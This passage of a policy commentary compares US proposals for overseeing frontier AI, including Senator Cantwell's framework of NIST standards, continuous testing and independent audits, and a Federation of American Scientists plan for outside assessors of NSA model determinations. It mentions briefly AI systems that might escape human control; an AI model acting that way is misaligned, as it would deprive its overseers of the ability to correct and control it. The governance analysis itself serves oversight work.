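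Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published a more ambitious framework on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that under the framework, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, including systems that might escape human control. Government testers and independent experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need and report serious incidents.

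I think Cantwell's framework is the most important of the three because it deals directly with the developer who says no. Its mandate also covers biological and chemical dangers that the NSA's threshold for hacking leaves out. But someone would have to choose the auditors, and if developers chose and paid them, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the laboratories that test voting machines. NIST normally cannot forbid anything, so another agency would have to act when a model failed. If NIST took as long on these standards as the voting committee did on its guidelines, auditors would have nothing current to check against.

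The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, to keep Executive Order 14409 and add a second opinion. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

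The plan would also have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. This easy improvement would let companies see whether they qualified and make it harder for the government to favour its friends.

The assessors are a good idea, but they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of these research centres and would choose which ones to use. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by having someone outside the department choose the assessors, and by letting each assessor say publicly whether it agreed with the NSA, even if its reasons had to stay secret.
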